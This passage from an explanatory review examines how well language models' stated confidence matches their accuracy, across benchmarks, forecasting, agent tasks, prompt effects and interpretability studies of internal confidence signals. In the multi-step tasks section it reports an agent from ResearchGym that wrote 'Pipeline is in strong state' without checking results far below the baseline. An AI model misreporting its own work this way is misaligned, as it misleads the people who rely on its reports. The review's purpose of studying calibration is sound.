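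The same check shows a difference between the two leading models. If each had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have scored 0.143 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 0.182. Gemini got more answers right (82.7% against 76.0%), but Claude's actual confidence scores improved its result more than Gemini's did.

Many of the stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated about 25% confidence but were right much more often. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

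The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. This person got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and a lower ECE (0.053) than any model. The paper suggests that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline, but one person can't represent people in general, and the 0.002 difference in Brier score is smaller than the variation across each leading model's three runs. One author wrote all the questions, and outsiders cannot inspect them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to long texts or conversations.

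### Are newer models better calibrated?

Models from around 2024 often gave nearly every answer the same high score. *Performance of the Large Language Models* used 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam and counted a score of 8 or more as high confidence. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Its answers were right 70% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it gave high confidence, so the score was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

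Anthropic's models have improved since then. On ConfidenceBench, the Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. The Sonnet models went from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. Better accuracy explains part of this, but if each Opus model had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, the score would have fallen less than half as much.

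In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but only the Claude models appeared to be improving at this.

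Newer models do not reliably do better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models. Within a generation, the larger model from each company had the better Brier score. Extra reasoning may also help. ConfidenceBench ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and got Brier scores of 0.141 at the lowest, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the highest. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so most of the improvement came from the confidence scores. However, three runs per setting are few for differences this small.

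Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim that the least competent models are the most overconfident. Their evidence comes mainly from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which stated 95.7% confidence but was right 23.3% of the time. These figures look unreliable. On one set of four-option questions, Kimi K2 got 6.6% right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. The paper also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's scores had a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41, but the highest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 100 with that mean is about 35. Software may have misread some of the answers. The pattern does not hold without Kimi K2, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was both more accurate and more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

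The developers have since released stronger models than any of these, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the release reports they checked.

### Forecasts

Questions about future events are a separate test of a model's confidence, because the answers cannot be in its training data. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a set of five studies from Carnegie Mellon University, compared chatbots with people on two forecasting tasks. The models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as an early reference point.

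ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and human participants predicted the winners of American football games from November 2023 to January 2024. ChatGPT's average confidence was 67.1%, and 66.4% of its predictions were correct. Bard's confidence averaged 65.7% and its accuracy was 56.7%, while the human participants averaged 58.7% confidence and 60.6% accuracy. Like System B in the earlier example, ChatGPT was calibrated on average, but its confidence did not reliably separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was only 0.55, with a confidence interval that included chance.

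In March 2024, the day before the Oscars, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners in nine categories. Over 15 runs, its expected number of correct predictions and the actual number both averaged 6.13. This match depends on only nine outcomes, because every run covered the same categories, and a single surprise winner could have made Gemini look overconfident.

### Revising confidence after a poor performance

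In their other three studies, Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their number of correct answers before and after a task. The first task was to recognize 20 quick sketches (data from May and June 2024), the second was to answer 22 difficult trivia questions (January and February 2025), and the third was to answer 30 questions about an unnamed university (March 2025). Nobody learned their results during the main rounds, so any revision had to come from the experience of answering.

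| Task | Respondent | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
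| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini recognized fewer than one in 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news story about the research, Bittel reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their estimates, but the full results are more mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates moved closer to its true score in both sets of questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's did so in the trivia. People's estimates moved further from their true score in the trivia, ending below the 11 correct answers that guessing would give.

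Barkan and colleagues went further by offering each model nine programming contracts in turn and showing it the outcome of each one it accepted before it decided on the next. Each success earned $1 and each failure cost $1. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

Even with this feedback, every model predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

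Barkan and colleagues found that every model's choices were consistent with its stated probabilities, after allowing for its attitude to risk. In the penalty experiment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, by contrast, models failed to abstain when their own confidence made abstaining the better choice. The models in Barkan's contract experiment saw their losses add up over several rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

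### Multi-step tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, editing code and running programs. Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' confidence becomes more accurate as they learn more about a task. They ran ten models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and asked each model to restate its confidence after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the last step than at the first.

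*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from a related set, SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the code, and separate copies with read-only access estimated its chance of success. Some of these copies followed the work in progress, and others saw only the task and the finished code change.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% / 50% / 75% of the work | Estimate from the finished change |
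|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% / 63% / 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% / 80% / 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% / 37% / 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop barely helped predict failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 17% three-quarters of the way through a task and 61% when it acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished change. The reviewers seem to have responded to how plausible the code looked.

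In one case, a copy of the model that saw only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success because a required setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. Another copy, which saw the finished change, estimated 82%, but the change failed. Across all the tasks, estimates made before the work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards for all three models, though the differences were not statistically significant.

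Given the hard-easy effect, we should expect large gaps here, since the models failed most of these tasks. On easier software problems, the same reviewers might look much better calibrated. A reviewer that could run the code would also have better evidence than one that could only read it.

Agents can be overconfident in words as well as numbers. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, describes one that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. The agent had just changed its code or started a new job and had not checked whether the change worked. This is one example, but the paper reports subtler versions in many runs.

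Measuring an agent's confidence step by step raises a problem that single questions don't. Several different actions may all lead to a solution, so there is often no clear answer to whether a given step was correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore compares the score at each step with the probability that the whole task will succeed:

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Here c_t is the confidence at step t, h_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds. According to the paper, pooling the scores from all steps mixes the agent's ability to predict success with the effects of task length and difficulty. Suppose ten easy tasks succeed after five steps each and ten hard ones fail after 50. An agent that lowers its confidence by one point at every step would get a pooled AUROC of 0.95, even though its scores at any given step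 would be the same for successful and failed tasks.

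## How much does the figure depend on how the model is asked?

A model states its confidence in reply to a prompt, so the prompt affects the score. Changing the scale, assigning the model a role or changing who seems to have written the answer can move the score by tens of points, even if the answer stays the same.

### Numbers, labels and decisions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured confidence in three ways on the same 3,000 factual and mathematical questions. They used five small models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored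 0.

If the three methods measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

The models' stated confidence was 90% or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Such a narrow spread of scores makes a strong correlation harder to find, which partly explains the low results. But the models' choices to answer or pass were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. By the same reasoning as for BAS, a 2-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that acted on a stated confidence of 90% or more would therefore always answer, but these models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated that much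 confidence.

Milder changes seem to matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. Adding verbal expressions to the prompt affected the scores more than changing the scale or a few words, and models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable. Stable confidence isn't necessarily accurate, since a model that wrote "95%" under every prompt would be perfectly stable.

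### Ownership bias

In the HaluEval test described earlier, the researchers told models that ready-made answers were their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested how much that attribution matters.

Chat software marks each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers took four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and placed each option in either the assistant's part or the user's. They asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The model had not chosen the answer in either case. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

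The study measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave to the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer seemed to be the model's own. The six open models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

| Measure | Average of six open models | Smallest and largest gap | GPT-5.2 |
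|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Seven labels | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The paper's figure of "up to 26%" is the largest of the three averages, so some individual models had much higher figures. The larger Llama model's stated confidence hardly changed.

Language models often agree too readily with users, which would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that an answer in the assistant's part of the conversation serves as evidence that the model was confident enough to give it. That inference would be reasonable in ordinary use, because an answer the model chose is more likely to be right than a random option. It fails here because the researchers chose the answers.

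Their proposed fix is to let the model answer, then put that answer in a user's message and ask for the score there. This requires no retraining and, on MMLU, reduced the average ECE from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for labels.

The design probably exaggerates the benefit. Because the models rated all four options, only a quarter of the rated answers were correct, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose, and these models chose correctly on 58% to 83% of the questions. Lowering confidence would make calibration worse for a model that was already underconfident. Three further tests provide better evidence because the models rated one answer per question, and average ECE was still 6 to 18 points lower when the answer seemed to come from the user.

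### Comparing stated confidence with token probability

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, and this can determine which kind of score looks better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave a short answer and a probability in a single reply. The researchers then varied the text before the answer and computed the answer's token probability each time, keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict fixed.

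The token probability of the same answers averaged 0.15 when measured after the bare question and 0.73 when measured after the prompt that had produced them. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Stated confidence was therefore better than token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones in the first measurement, but worse in the second.

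The same happened with calibration. The difference in ECE between the two kinds of score averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed it by an average of 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the switch reversed which kind of score had the lower ECE.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short answer, not from the request for a probability. This is probably the same problem as in the Rwanda example, because a bare question also invites full-sentence answers. The paper concludes that no context is neutral and recommends computing token probability in the prompt where the score will be used. A cut-off chosen in one context does not carry over to another.

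Stated confidence also varied with the form of the answer. When the researchers supplied two correct versions of an answer, the models gave the standard version 11 points more confidence than the first listed alias. They gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. They also gave their own wrong answers about 4 points more than another model's, without being told which model had written them. Familiarity may explain this preference, but it can't explain the ownership result on MMLU, where the same options appeared in both positions.

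### An audit of small models

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited 15 open models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Its main results on stated confidence come from five of them, which have about 3 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions under five versions of the prompt and was then asked for its confidence in a follow-up request.

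On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the five models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher. At that accuracy, a model that wrote "90%" after every answer would be overconfident by 61 to 74 points. These were small models on a very hard test, so the result doesn't show the usual gap for language models. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probability.

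In the main request, the researchers asked for a decimal between 0 and 1. When they asked for a percentage instead, the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the models. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 points to 32, though the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the prompt.

Some replies contained no readable score. With one version of the question, software could read a score in only 0.2% of the replies from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on a sentiment test, and in 42% on MMLU-Pro. With another version, which made the identical request for confidence, the shares were 99% and 95%. The researchers limited replies to eight tokens, so a short preamble could have left no room for the number. Asking for a percentage raised the lowest share from 0.2% to 32%.

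Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, test and prompt with fewer than 80% readable replies. Leaving out unreadable replies, like leaving out refusals, can make a model look better calibrated than it is.

Grading software can cause a similar problem. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the five models' average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14% when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. The software was grading the first character of each reply, which was now usually the start of a sentence. Searching the same replies for the final answer gave an accuracy of 76%. Calibration measured from the original grades would have shown severe overconfidence that the models did not have.

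### Personas

Developers often assign a model a role, such as "expert", before a conversation starts. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate their score in that role. All three models stated more confidence as experts and less as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

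The estimate is ambiguous because a model asked to play a layman might be predicting how well a real layman would do. That would be a reasonable response to the prompt, but a poor estimate of how accurate the model's own answers are.

Llama and Claude also stated less confidence when playing female roles than male ones, while GPT-4o showed little difference. The results on race are harder to interpret because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists that persona among those that made most models underconfident.

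Changing only the tone of a prompt can change the confidence a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised the stated confidence of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

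### Asking before the answer

Xu and colleagues also propose asking for confidence separately from the answer. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model first estimates how many of ten questions it can answer correctly, then answers them in response to a separate prompt. The closest comparison is a quiz prompt, where the model answers the ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply.

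| Model | Average ECE, quiz prompt | Average ECE, answer-free |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 13.2% |

These averages come from the paper's results for nine subject and difficulty levels. Its summary column appears to swap the Claude and GPT-4o figures, which also affects its claim that the method cut GPT-4o's error by 58% compared with an ordinary request for an answer and a confidence score. The per-subject results give a reduction of about 43%.

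The improvement was mainly on hard questions. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, its ECE worsened from 5.0% with the quiz prompt to 17.1% with the answer-free method. Lowering confidence helps when a model is overconfident but otherwise makes calibration worse, as with the fix for ownership bias.

A more basic limit is that the method cannot be used to label individual claims. The model makes one estimate for all ten questions before answering any of them, so the estimate does not show which answers to doubt.

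### Confidence during a debate

Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect a model's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately stated its probability of winning after each of its speeches. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the second round and 83.3% after the third. At the end of 61.7% of the debates, both models gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

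The paper overstates this last result by calling it a logical impossibility. Each model stated its confidence after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, and two debaters with different information can each reasonably expect to win the same debate. But every debate has one winner and one loser, so the confidence of calibrated debaters must average 50% over many debates. An average of 83.3% therefore shows overconfidence without anyone having to judge who won. This is useful because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

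When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they began at 50.0% on average but still ended at 57.1%. When a prompt asked them to consider why the opponent might win, their confidence rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

These scores are about winning an argument for an assigned side, not about whether a claim is true. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) studied conversations meant to change a model's mind, and found that confidence fell progressively when the model changed its position. Asking for a confidence score can also change the behaviour being studied, since it made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

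### What a published result should disclose

To repeat a measurement of stated confidence, another researcher needs at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including any assigned role and earlier conversation |
| Scale | The range or list of labels, and how labels become numbers |
| Order | Whether the score comes before the answer, in the same reply or in a later request |
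| Answer rated | Its exact wording, who produced it and whose part of the conversation contains it |
| Unreadable replies | How software finds the score, how often it fails under each prompt, and what happens to the failures |

The way labels are converted into numbers can by itself determine the result. Ghosh and colleagues initially gave each label the accuracy of the answers that had received it. This was circular because it tested the scores against the same outcomes used to set them, so they switched to fixed values.

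*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows how to handle replies that are hard to parse. Its software normally took the number after the word "Probability", but for 331 of 19,604 replies it used the first number between 0 and 1 instead. The researchers reported this, repeated the analysis without those replies and got almost the same result. Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend testing at least two requests for confidence that differ in scale, phrasing and output format before treating a result as a property of the model.

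## Does stated confidence report something inside the model?

If changing the assigned role or the rating scale can move a confidence score by tens of points, the score might depend only on the prompt. Comparing scores with outcomes can't show whether it does, because scores can be calibrated without being faithful to the model's internal state, or the reverse.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions about obscure bridges and each gets 50 right. The first is faithful because it has an internal estimate of 0.9 for every answer and writes "90%". The second writes "50%" only because people in its training text tended to write that about obscure bridges.

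Researchers could tell the faithful model from the imitating one with an experiment. If they lowered the faithful model's internal estimate to 0.4, it would write a lower figure, while the imitating model has no such estimate to lower. They can try this on open models, whose internal workings they can inspect and change.

### The imitation view

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model's stated confidence is just more text. In their view, the model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example from a correction based on known outcomes. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for a different class of model, trained directly on quantitative records.

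The imitation view starts from the premise that models learn phrases like "90% sure" from people. Everything a language model outputs is learned this way, including correct answers to sums. A model may still use some internal signal to choose between "90%" and "60%". The imitation view implies that there is no such signal, or at least none that concerns the model's own answer.

### Finding the signal

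A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers can use at that token and at later ones. The activations at one token cannot depend on the tokens that follow it.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this fact to work out when a model forms its confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered a set of trivia questions. A new prompt then showed it each question with its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt told Gemma not to reason and ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote the label.

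Gemma could compute its confidence from the question and answer when it reaches the final colon. Or it could assess the answer as it finishes processing it, store that assessment, and retrieve it at the colon. Changing the activations at the line break right after the answer can distinguish these explanations. The line break comes before the request for a confidence label, so its activations can't depend on the request. If changing them changes the label, they already contained information about confidence.

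The first experiment used steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 it had rated "No chance", then took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding the difference at the line break raised Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it lowered Gemma's confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, as expected if the signal formed at the line break and moved to the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

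Next came patching, which restores part of a computation that the researchers have disrupted. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest label. They then put back the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, and measured how much of the loss this repaired:

recovery = (patched − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

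At layer 25, the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. For example, if the disruption had lowered confidence from 0.90 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.26. The line break therefore carries enough information to restore part of the confidence.

Noising tests whether a model's output depends on the information at a particular position. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted Gemma's confidence ratings, which suggests that Gemma normally uses the information there to produce them.

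The activations at the line break might still represent the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To check, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. When they replaced the activations for a high-confidence answer with those for a low-confidence one, Gemma gave the answer a lower confidence rating, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not produce these shifts, so the activations seem to carry information specific to confidence.

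### How much passes through the line break?

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the route from the line break to the final colon changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the direct route from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than a control did. They conclude that Gemma does not compute its confidence from scratch at the colon.

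With the longer prompt, however, about 20% of ratings changed when no later token could use the line break, compared with about 70% when no later token could use the answer. When the line break alone could use the answer, 40% still changed, so a good deal of information about the answer must reach the rating without passing through the line break. The model could do some of the assessment at the many tokens between the line break and the colon, after the request has begun. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism, though not the only one, but their experiments are stronger evidence that it exists than that it is dominant.

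The prompt may also encourage an early assessment, because its first sentence attributes the earlier answer to the model. Ordinary conversations have no such sentence. Because of the ownership bias described earlier, attributing an answer to a model can also raise the model's confidence in it.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break played the same role with maths and multiple-choice questions, with a scale from 0 to 100, and in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect. The written reasoning before the answer also contained information about confidence, so the model probably did not need the line break.

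### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal is just a summary of token probabilities. They predicted Gemma's stated confidence from six such summaries, including the average and lowest probability among the answer's tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variation. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The second figure comes from a linear probe, a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The exact figure depends on how the researchers fit the probe. With a different setting, activations at the line break explained about 75% of the variation, while those at the last token before the answer explained about 20%. Changing the activations at that token, which determine the first word of the answer, had no effect on confidence. Gemma therefore seems to rate its answer using information it did not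 have when it started writing.

But this extra information did not make the ratings more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their experiments show where some of the information is located and that it affects the rating, but provide less evidence about what it consists of. It could include how familiar the topic is, or how confidently people tend to write about it. The results are therefore compatible with a weaker version of the imitation view, in which a model learns what kinds of answers people state confidently and applies this as it finishes its own. They are evidence against the stronger version, in which the model has no internal signal about its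 answer and chooses its confidence only when asked.

These findings also help explain why the form of the request matters so much. A request that comes after the answer can't change the activations at the line break. If two such requests produce different scores for the same answer, the difference must arise later, as the model turns what it has stored into words or numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a large difference of this kind. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could choose to abstain, and 80% on a numerical scale. *Wired for Overconfidence* traces inflated confidence to a small group of connected components inside the model and reports that adjusting them substantially improved calibration.

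### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

A model might also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such information in open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. They had the model attempt each question 50 times and counted how often it was right, then trained a linear probe to predict this success rate from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 when they grouped the results into bins.

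A separate probe learned to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem but told it not to try solving it. This probe explained up to 85% of the variation on new questions, compared with 55% for the accuracy probe. The two probes used very different combinations of activations. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposed.

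The evidence does not establish Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. They trained the accuracy probe to predict the model's actual results from activations taken before it began to answer. The probe may have learned to recognize hard questions from their topic or length. That information helps predict errors, but its presence in the activations does not show that the model uses it as an estimate of its own accuracy.

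Probes at right angles do not prove that the signals are unrelated either. Suppose a model has just two activations, x and y, and that the accuracy probe uses only x while the confidence probe uses only y. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine similarity is 0. But if x and y have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, so do the two signals. In general, for probe weights u and v and activations h,

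Cov(u·h, v·h) = uᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The cosine similarity leaves Σ out.

Miao and Ungar recognize the problem and report four further tests, which compare ten directions for accuracy with ten for confidence. Not all of these tests address the problem. For example, in one test they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations and could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before. The same would happen in the example above, because removing x leaves y unchanged.

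A better test was to predict stated confidence from the accuracy directions alone, and accuracy from the confidence directions alone. This would explain 81% of the variation in the example, but it explained at most 5.6% in the actual model. In another test, the most strongly correlated combinations of the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40. These results suggest that the two signals were only weakly related.

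### The reported reversal

Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that also asked the model to solve the problem. This time they defined the confidence direction as the difference in average activations between questions with high and low stated confidence, and defined the accuracy direction the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26. With the combined prompt, it was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63.

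They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They hypothesize that hard problems produce strong activity inside the model, which then affects its confidence rating as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty.

The prompts in the paper's appendix make this explanation doubtful. The combined prompt asks for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the researchers say they used activations from the end of the prompt. At that point, the model had not written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. The instruction to solve the problem, or some other difference between the prompts, may have caused the reversal. A prompt that asked for the solution first would test the hypothesis more directly.

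The +0.26 is also well above the 0.04 from the linear probes, even though both measure the relationship between accuracy and confidence in the same model. How closely the two directions align depends on how the researchers define them.

### Steering confidence towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar showed that they could control stated confidence. They collected ratings under 11 versions of the prompt, ranging from an instruction to be extremely uncertain to no instruction. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Because each comparison used a single question, the difference should reflect confidence rather than the question's difficulty.

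Adding or subtracting this direction moved Llama's average confidence on maths problems from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. A direction found with maths problems also changed confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions, though its effect on Qwen was much smaller. Directions taken from models before post-training also changed the confidence of their post-trained versions, so post-training had not completely replaced the mechanism.

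The repair combines this control with the accuracy probe. For each question, the probe predicts how likely the model is to succeed. The software then looks up how much steering makes the model state that figure on average, and applies it while the model gives its rating. The model solves the problem in a separate run, because steering both tasks together reduced its accuracy.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
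|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

These figures are for maths problems. They come from averaging the model's rating over 50 samples per question, so a single steered reply would be noisier. Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but the figures work out to reductions of about fourfold for Llama, 11-fold for Mistral and threefold for Qwen.

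The repair shows that a model's activations contain enough information for a well-calibrated score, but not that the model has learned to report that information, because the probe determines the target and the steering pushes the model towards it. Someone with access to the probe could show its prediction to the user without asking the model for a rating.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as a failure to use what the model knows. But a stored signal can determine what the model says and still track correctness poorly. The faithful model in the bridge example had such a signal, an internal estimate of 0.9 for every question.

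The papers also measure different kinds of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues studied a model's confidence in an answer it had just given, while Miao and Ungar studied its confidence, before answering, that it could solve a problem. Gemma is also three to four times as large as Miao and Ungar's models and had an ECE of 0.12 on its trivia questions, so its stored signal may be better. Running Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe at Gemma's line break, and then changing only the part of the activations that tracks accuracy, would show whether that part affects its confidence rating.

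For now, whether stated confidence counts as faithful can depend on which internal quantity it is compared with. In Gemma, stated confidence partly follows the stored signal but is only weakly related to token probability.

### Comparing words with internal measures

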